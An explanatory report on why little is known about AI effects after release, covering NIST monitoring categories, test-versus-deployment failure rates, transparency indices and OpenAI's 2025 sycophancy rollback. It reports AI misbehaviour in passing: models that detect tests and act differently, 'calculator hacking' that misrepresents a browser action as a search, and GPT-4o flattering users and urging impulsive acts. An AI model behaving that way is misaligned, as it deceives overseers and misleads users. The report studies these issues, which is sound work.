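# Why so little is known about the effects of AI in use, and the gap between testing before release and monitoring after it

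## What testing before release can show, and what only monitoring after release can show

AI companies test their models before release, and the larger ones publish many of the results in documents called system cards. After release, people use the models for office work, homework, medical questions and much else, but far less information about this use reaches anyone outside the company. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, wrote that governments and the public had very little information about how people use AI and how it affects society. Secrecy is part of the reason, but some information would still be missing if every developer published every test, because some of the quantities that determine harm do not exist until people start using the system.

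If a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the company that trained the underlying model is the *developer*, and the pharmacy chain, which uses the model in its own product, is the *deployer*. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, in keeping with the European Union's AI Act, but uses the term "provider", which includes anyone who makes a model available to others, whether or not they trained it.

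*Pre-release evaluation* means testing a model or product before the public can use it, mostly under controlled conditions. For example, a developer might ask the model 10,000 questions about medicines and have pharmacists grade the answers. *Post-release monitoring* means any measurement, continuous or occasional, of the system once it is in real use. Much of it starts from *usage data*, which includes conversations, logs, and counts of users and tasks.

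Suppose a customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and the chatbot leaves out the risk of bleeding. So far this is only a bad output. If she takes both and ends up in hospital, it is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If the pharmacist notices at the counter, it is a near miss, which some databases and laws count and others do not. *Impact* is broader and covers whatever the system's use changes for people or society. It includes the customers whom the chatbot correctly warned off a dangerous combination and those who have stopped asking the pharmacist anything, neither of whom would appear in an incident report.

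Speech recognition illustrates the difference between a system's output and its impact. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that these systems consistently do worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester can measure that error rate in a laboratory. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors can enter the official record and affect judgments. Learning how often that happens would require studying the courts, because it depends on who checks the transcripts and how carefully.

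### Six things to monitor

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of monitoring after release, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), who worked at or with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began in April 2025 with 23 papers and used them to draft a list of monitoring categories, with some help from three language models that proposed groupings of the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May, one each for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. (They put total attendance at over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Attendees criticised the draft categories, two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

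Nobody recorded the workshops, so the document's quotations come from notes. Many of the participants were invited for their expertise. The document is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how much monitoring anyone does. Its scope is also narrower than "impact" as defined above, since it excludes broad economic trends and the spread of AI through society.

The six categories, applied to the pharmacy chatbot, look like this:

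| Category | What NIST wants to know | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system keeps working as intended | Are answers about medicines as accurate as at launch? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | How often is the chatbot slow or unavailable? |
| Human factors | Whether people get high-quality, transparent results | Do customers understand the answers, and do they still ask the pharmacist? |
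| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | Can someone extract another customer's prescriptions? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Does it meet privacy and pharmacy regulations? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Do dangerous drug combinations become rarer in the population? |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Attendees and papers together also raised a wider range of problems with human factors than with any other category. Rao and colleagues infer, cautiously, that the subject is "relatively underexplored". Practitioners said they did not understand some basic matters well: how people change their behaviour after using a system for a while, what users intend by a request, and who the users are. One attendee said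 it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which adopts NIST's six categories for its own scheme, takes a similar view. It says that there are no good benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the interaction of people with AI, and that it is unclear where an evaluator should begin.

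### From failure rates to harm

The core of the difficulty fits in a short formula. Divide all use of a system into contexts, for example medicine questions from adults, medicine questions from teenagers, and complaints about opening hours. For each context *c*, let *n* be the number of times it arises in a year, *p* the probability that the system fails when it does, and *s* the average cost of such a failure. The harm to expect in a year is

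*H* = Σ *n*(*c*) × *p*(*c*) × *s*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all contexts. A tester can estimate the middle term, *p*, for the contexts that he or she thought to include. The other two terms depend on people. How many teenagers ask about medicines is a fact about the customers, and what a wrong answer costs depends on whether the customer acts on it before someone else catches the mistake. A tester can guess at both numbers, but only use reveals them.

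Suppose the chatbot receives a million questions a year about combining medicines and gets one in 1,000 dangerously wrong. If one in 100 of the customers who receive these 1,000 bad answers acts on them without asking anybody, ten people are harmed. Then the chain closes its telephone advice line. Twice as many customers use the chatbot, and one in 20 of those who receive a bad answer now acts on it without checking. There are 2,000 bad answers and 100 people harmed, ten times as many as before, although the model and its test score have not changed.

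Even the middle term remains uncertain after a good test score. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%, so a developer who sees no failures can put the upper limit on the rate at about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. (By the rule of three, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) Over a billion conversations, that limit allows up to 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but to reduce the limit to 300 failures in a billion conversations, the developer would need ten million tests without a failure.

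The calculation also assumes that the developer drew the tests at random from real use, but testers usually write them or pick them because they are difficult. If no test resembles a question typed in misspelt Spanish by an 80-year-old on six prescriptions, then the 10,000 clean results put no limit on the failure rate for people like him. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that these models have too many different uses for anyone to design tests for every failure in advance.

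Multiplying a failure rate by a number of uses is a simplification. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this for a single context and presents the result as a first approximation, because the calculation treats each answer as independent and the operating conditions as fixed. The result also depends on the definition of failure. The paper uses three: harmful answers only; harmful answers and failures to refuse; and both of these plus gibberish. A developer that reports one rate has chosen a definition, even if it doesn't tell readers which.

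### Test scores beside rates in use

Researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have published a rare comparison of the two kinds of number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set the scores from one of the company's standard safety tests beside the rates at which the same kinds of bad answer turned up in ChatGPT after release. The test consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026, six of the nine comparable categories looked like this:

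| Kind of bad answer | Unsafe answers in the test | Observed in use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |

OpenAI chose the test prompts for their difficulty, so the two columns should not be expected to match. But a reader also could not work out the second column from the first. In the test, the unsafe share for violence was more than twice that for sexual content, while in use the rate for violence was about an eighth of the rate for sexual content. For extremism, the test found no unsafe answers from any of four successive models, while the rate in use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. The higher rate would come to 46,000 in a billion answers.

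The test is also a poor guide to how the rate in use changes from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the test score for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate in use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The test predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance.

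Their remedy is to build the test from usage data. They take recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the new model write the next answer, and count the bad ones. For the frequency of each context in the formula, they use its frequency among the previous model's users. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, but its forecasts of actual rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. They found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product, which engineers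 may be able to remove.

Rare failures are harder to catch in testing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such catastrophes.

The comparison has its own limits. The data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. An AI model graded the answers one at a time, so the comparison could count bad answers but could not show what users did afterwards. The consequences of each failure are therefore unknown.

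### Why the answer changes after release

A language model can give different answers to the same question. A test that asks each question only once will therefore nearly always miss a failure that occurs one time in 1,000. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ roughly tenfold in how many failures to expect at large scale.

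Users also change. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes how clinicians and members of the public adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, so even a test set drawn from the first month of use would go out of date. Companies change their products too. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. A change of tone can therefore invalidate earlier test results on accuracy. Flattery by GPT-4o publicly embarrassed OpenAI in 2025, after an update to the model.

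Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of bad answer, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. They cannot say how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI was also adjusting the standing instructions it gives the models. The distinction hardly matters to anyone relying on tests, because both kinds of change happen after the test.

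*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some recent models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do. This makes test results an even weaker guide to how models will behave in use.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that scripted tests remove the variability of real people and so miss effects that build up over many conversations, such as a growing reliance on the system. The formula above also misses these effects, because it adds up failures as if each did a fixed amount of harm. A customer who has had 200 correct answers from the pharmacy chatbot is probably less likely to double-check the next one, so a mistake then does more harm than the same mistake would have done in her first week.

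### The limits of monitoring

Monitoring cannot replace testing, most obviously because it detects a failure after somebody has met it. That is tolerable for a bad film recommendation, but a developer would want to know before release about a fault that could help someone build a weapon. Deliberately difficult tests are designed to find such faults, even though they poorly predict how often failures occur in everyday use. Williams and colleagues criticise these tests as forecasts but keep them for this purpose.

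A second problem is that the pharmacists know the correct reply to each test question, but someone has to establish the correct reply to a real one afterwards. Rao and colleagues cite work describing such labels as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Asking users does not solve this. A workshop attendee warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and a customer who received a wrong but plausible answer has no reason to complain.

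Slow harm is especially hard to detect. If a chatbot makes thousands of people a little less likely to see a doctor, no single conversation contains an incident, and the effect may not be noticeable in any one person's life. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that incident reporting can capture this kind of harm. Detecting it would take a study that follows people over months or years and estimates what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

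Much monitoring data falls short on that last requirement, a comparison group. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines when the records that companies and regulators collect to spot problems can support a claim that one system is safer than another. Its example is automated driving, but its conditions apply to chatbots too. A count of failures must be divided by the *exposure*, the number of conversations, patients or miles in which a failure could have happened. Otherwise, a system can look more dangerous only because more people use it. The systems must also have worked under similar circumstances, and the people counting must have defined and recorded failures in the same way. Fifty incidents among the pharmacy chatbot's users mean little unless we know how many customers use it and how often people who ask a pharmacist or search the web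 make the same mistake.

Even with complete data, people may disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about which definition of fairness the tool should meet.

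### Who holds the data

Filling in all three terms of the formula requires information from several places, which Stein and colleagues sort into three kinds. *Integration and usage information* covers which companies build on a model, in what industries and regions, and with how many requests. *Application usage information* covers what people do inside a particular product, such as screening CVs or asking for therapy, and whether the product lets the model use tools such as a web browser. *Impact and incident information* covers accidents, near misses and effects on society, which researchers track through incident reports, surveys of affected people and indicators such as employment rates.

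From the first two kinds, an analyst can learn how often each context arises and, if conversations are graded, how often the AI fails. Only the third kind shows how much harm failures do. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link all three, so that an investigator could, for example, trace an incident back to the logs of the conversation that led to it. Their paper is a position paper, and its supporting evidence comes from medicines, healthcare and transport, where they judge monitoring to have been "at least partly effective".

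Linking records of AI use to records of what happened afterwards is hard because different parties hold them. This is true even in the simplest case, where one company develops the model, hosts it (runs it on computers it owns or rents) and operates the application. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, so it holds the conversations. It can see that someone asked about two medicines, but it has no record of whether that person took them.

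In many other products the roles are separate. Duolingo built a version of its language-learning app on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it receives its learners' usage data. The model's host also processes the requests, but users and application companies often expect it to respect their privacy. Stein and colleagues note that a host might process such data only in anonymous form, for safety monitoring or commercial reasons. Where the host is a third company, the developer may have even less access to the data. Microsoft, for example, has hosted a model from the French developer Mistral on its cloud servers. Rao and colleagues, quoting an earlier study of transparency, write that developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from its customers, and passes the information on. Contracts and privacy law can forbid deployers from sharing this information,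 and workshop attendees complained that there was little incentive to share it anyway.

Deployers are closest to the people affected. A hospital can see whether a doctor followed an AI system's suggestion and what happened to the patient. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* therefore has the developer monitor technical instability and drift (a gradual change in how well the system performs), while the organisation that adopts the product monitors its effects on clinical work or users' safety. It warns that separate stores of data may prevent anyone from combining what the two find. Each deployer also sees only its own customers, so ten hospitals could each meet the same rare fault once and take it for an accident. A deployer also may not know what its own staff are doing. Attendees at the NIST workshops mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool at work but use a personal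 account for some of their questions.

Users know best what happened to them, but they seldom know which model produced an answer or whether others had the same problem. Outside researchers can send questions to a system and study the replies, but they cannot see other people's conversations. Vadlamani and colleagues describe what each party can access, from internal teams to ordinary users, and conclude that none has complete visibility.

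Information about use is least complete for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and some developers, including Meta and Mistral, have published theirs so that anyone can download and run the model. If users run it on rented cloud servers, their requests still pass through the cloud company. But companies and individuals can also run it on their own machines, and then any logs stay with them. Stein and colleagues expect these operators to be too small and scattered for anyone to collect usage data from them at scale. The developer also cannot correct faults in those copies, and an attendee at the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "impossible to retract".

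## How much developers publish about use and effects

Researchers have tried to measure how much of what companies know about how their models are used reaches the public. They have scored companies on their disclosures, counted research papers, and graded published evaluations of models' social impact. Their most recent data are from late 2025.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the makers of foundation models (large models that can serve as the basis of many products) on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about one piece of information. Of these, 34 concern how the model was made, including its training data and the computing power used; 30 concern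 the model itself, including its test results; and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

Seven companies filed a report that addressed every indicator. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched company websites, technical documents and filings with regulators. Two team members independently gave each answer one point or none. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct its answers or add to them, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

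A company gets a point for publishing a specified fact, whether or not the fact reflects well on it. For example, one indicator covers the water used in training, and a company that reports using a huge amount gets the same point as one that reports using very little.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by two other companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. (The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the scores.)

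### Scores for use, impact and monitoring

Three groups of indicators directly concern what happens after release. The table compares them with the groups on capabilities and risks, where developers report most of their testing. Each score is the share of available points that the companies earned.

| Group | Indicators | All 13 companies | Without IBM and Writer | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
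| Capabilities | 4 | 40% | 36% | 1 |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | 25% | 4 |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | 13% | 6 |
| Impact | 7 | 29% | 18% | 4 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% | 34% | 4 |

The gap between testing and use is much bigger in the individual indicators than in these averages, where monitoring scores higher than capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published the results of capability tests. The capabilities average is low because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and because no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. None of the 13 published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

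The relatively high score for monitoring comes mostly from policies. The indicators in this group include a reward scheme for people who find flaws, a procedure for reporting flaws, a safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test a product in good faith), coordination with governments, and a way for users to send feedback. These are useful, but a company can earn most of the points without publishing anything its monitoring has found.

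The index's "impact" indicators also cover less than the word suggests. Six of the seven cover which products use the model, how many people use the developer's own products each month, how use divides between consumers and businesses, and who the largest business and government customers are. The seventh covers whether the developer provides an assessment of benefits. None covers harm, so a company could score seven out of seven without anyone learning whether its model had hurt people. In the harm formula, these indicators help estimate the number of times each context arises, but they provide almost no information about how much harm a failure does. Earlier editions covered effects more directly, including which sectors of the economy the model had affected.

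IBM and Writer earned 9 of the 16 points that all the companies together received for usage data. Under a rule introduced in 2025, a company also gets the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer said they did not know how much their customers used their models or for what purposes. This probably explains how Writer got full marks for usage data in a year when no company published detailed figures on the amount of use. The rule is defensible because it is useful to know where information is missing, but it means that some points were awarded to companies that had no data to publish.

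Among the companies with popular chatbots, Anthropic scored highest on usage data, with three points out of five, partly because it had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. OpenAI, which has also published a study of how people use ChatGPT, got one point. Google and Meta got none.

All 13 companies publish rules on what people may do with their models. They scored an average of 69% on the five indicators about these rules and their enforcement. It is therefore much easier to find out what a developer forbids than how often its users break the rules.

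Some of the figures that companies publish are of little help without usage totals. Several companies have disclosed the environmental impact of an average exchange with a chatbot, but calculating the total impact requires the number of exchanges, which most companies don't publish. For the same reason, outsiders cannot turn a published failure rate into a number of failures.

Published information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that filed no report, the team ran a search program built on Anthropic's Claude 4 alongside its own search. The program missed things the researchers had found and returned some irrelevant results. But for an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked, and nearly nine of those 13 concerned the period after release. Wan and colleagues suggest that facts about how a model is made tend to be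 in a few long documents, which people read better than the program did. Information about use seems to be scattered over many web pages.

### How much of the fall is real

The index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Several things changed at once, so the averages alone don't establish that companies became more open for a year and then less so.

One reason for the 17-point drop in the overall average is a change in which companies were scored, which accounts for roughly two thirds of it. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), which averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

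Even the average for the nine companies is a poor guide to how each one's score changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own results page, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Four others lost fewer than ten, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Without Mistral, the average would have fallen by only a point or two.

The indicators changed as well. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The researchers made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and several became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to get, including the one that helped companies without usage data. Some indicators that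 used to cover all of a company's data sources now cover only the top five. Nobody knows how the nine companies would have scored in 2025 on the old indicators.

Fewer companies also took part in 2025. Of the 19 companies that the team contacted in 2024, 14 (74%) filed reports, compared with 7 of 23 (30%) in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Participation affects the scores because a company can use its report to publish information for the first time. In 2024, companies did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise. Part of the drop in 2025 came from companies no longer filing reports.

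In 2025, companies that filed a report averaged 54 points and those that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap must come from the reports themselves, and some from secretive companies being less likely to file one. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two with six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the model's weights are open. The companies that filed averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others 3.5. So the companies that did not file do seem less open in general, but not by nearly as much as their total scores suggest.

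Mistral's 37-point fall reflects both its absence from the exercise and a real change in how it releases its best models. It filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model went from open weights to closed weights. The move to closed weights by itself lost the company a point and probably made others harder to get.

Still, some companies clearly did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power used in training, and its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, which included the kinds of behaviour it had restricted, but none for Llama 4. These companies had disclosed the same information before, so neither the new indicators nor the new companies can explain the change.

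Most of these withdrawals concern how companies build their models, but OpenAI also disclosed less about how it enforces its rules on use. In 2024 the company pointed to GPT-4's system card, which described automated detection of misuse, human reviewers, and warnings and bans for repeat offenders. The system card for o3, the model scored in 2025, has much less on the subject. It mentions that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may break the rules.

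The decline was real, in that several large developers withdrew particular facts and fewer companies were willing to take part. But 17 points is a poor measure of its size, and I know of no way to get a better one from these scores.

The index cannot show a decline in disclosure about use and effects, because most of the relevant indicators were new in 2025: four of the five on usage data, six of the seven on impact, and all of those on monitoring. The scores do show that companies disclose little, and in the 2023 edition every company was already opaque about the effects of its models after release.

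### Research papers

Companies can also publish what they learn as research, which the index only partly captures. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) of the AI Disclosures Project, argues for giving outsiders more access to data on deployed systems. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities.

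They first searched the papers for work on safety and reliability, using a list of words that included "risk", "bias" and "evaluation". About half contained at least one of the words. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen the titles and abstracts of these papers. This ruled out about two thirds and left 1,178. A language model also sorted each remaining paper into one of eight categories. The companies' papers were concentrated in testing and in alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. The category for risks after release stayed small throughout.

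The paper's most striking figures are that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones deal with high-stakes areas of use. These do not come from the language model's sorting. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, including those outside safety, for words connected with eight subjects, among them medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, they found 67 corporate papers out of 1,527 and 217 academic papers out of 3,578. (The appendix gives smaller totals, which would make the shares about 5% and 7%.)

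The result depends heavily on the choice of search terms. The medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms unless its abstract used one of them. For finance, the word "financial" was enough, so a laboratory test of how well a model reads financial statements would count even if no bank had ever used the model. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The 4% is therefore a rough measure of the share of papers on certain subjects, and the share that used data from real deployments could be higher or lower.

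In a smaller but more relevant exercise in the same paper, the researchers used two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation by whether they dealt substantively with systems in use, for example through user studies, live monitoring or records of real activity. The estimated share was between 15% and 35%, though the models could not classify many of the papers. This is much more than 4%, but it still means that most published evaluation work is done in the laboratory.

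Some of the counts are so low that better search terms would probably make little difference. After the adjustment for authorship, there were six corporate and 16 academic papers on behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Universities published more than six times as many papers on misinformation as companies did (53 against eight), but only a little over twice as many papers overall.

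The collection also leaves out system cards, and the researchers did not gather papers from Meta's website. It ends in March 2025, so it misses OpenAI's later comparison of its test scores with the rates of bad answers in ChatGPT, the kind of corporate paper that Strauss and colleagues found to be scarce. A count of publications also cannot measure how much research companies do but do not publish.

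### Evaluations of social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report about their own models with what others report. It examines 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It looks for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

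Reports could score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 if it gave a vague assurance that the developer checks for the problem, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to interpret it. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and the third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

The two groups of reports were selected differently. Reuel and colleagues included developers' reports because a model had been released, so a report that ignored all seven subjects lowered the developers' average. They found the third-party work by searching for evaluations of those subjects, so a university that had evaluated nothing could not lower the third-party average. The third-party average of 2.64 shows that outsiders who publish an evaluation usually describe it well, but not that they have evaluated most models.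 The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a bad test can still get a 3.

The developers' low score is still informative on its own. Their reports on new models usually said little or nothing about these subjects, and only 8% mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Developers evidently can publish information on environmental costs, because they used to publish more of it. Reporting on these costs dropped sharply, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the first figure rests on only four models.

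The trend in reporting on bias is less clear. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting had declined at Meta, Google and Anthropic from one model to the next. Meta gave detailed results for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest. However, the average for all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The later quarter included only 11 models, so the rise may just reflect which companies released something.

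Despite the paper's title, the seven subjects are mostly properties of models and of how companies make them. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. For the pharmacy chatbot, their survey would cover a test of whether it answers worse in Spanish than in English, but not a study of whether Spanish-speaking customers end up in hospital more often.

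Third parties can run the language test, but they cannot find out how much electricity training used or what the data labellers earned unless the developer tells them. They also choose which models to examine, and most of their work is on American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is because those models are the most popular, but note that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get because developers rarely report them.

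## ChatGPT in 2025: a fault that tests missed and harm figures only OpenAI could count

In 2025 OpenAI twice published unusually detailed information about ChatGPT in use. In May it explained why it had withdrawn an update that made the chatbot flatter its users. In October it estimated how many people's conversations showed signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Reporters and courts have since added to both accounts, but almost all the numbers still come from OpenAI.

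### How the update went wrong

ChatGPT's default model in April 2025 was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already changed the model's personality several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers make each update partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

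The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

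An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in the weights can reverse the model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

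OpenAI had four main kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI mentions |
| A/B test (a trial of the new version on a small share of users) | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
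| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some found it slightly off |

None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, estimated in an essay reprinted as *Moral hazard* in DT Next that a company could test for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power.

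The A/B test failed for a different reason. It put the model in front of real users but measured their approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to win. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well. To catch the fault, the test would have needed another measure, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use develops over time.

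Only the expert testers noticed anything, and OpenAI overruled them because the numbers looked good. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them described a Slack messaging channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back each day. If these employees are right, some staff had identified the fault by name before release, but OpenAI had no measure of it to weigh against the rise in use.

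### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

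OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes and their known limitations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, compared that account to a good report on a service outage. Companies rarely explain why their own checks failed in as much detail as OpenAI did.

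There is a good case that the system worked, because people's use of the model exposed the fault within three days and OpenAI had a working version to return to. As the company pointed out, no set of tests can cover everything. A developer that tried to rule out every such fault in advance would release improvements much more slowly and might still miss some.

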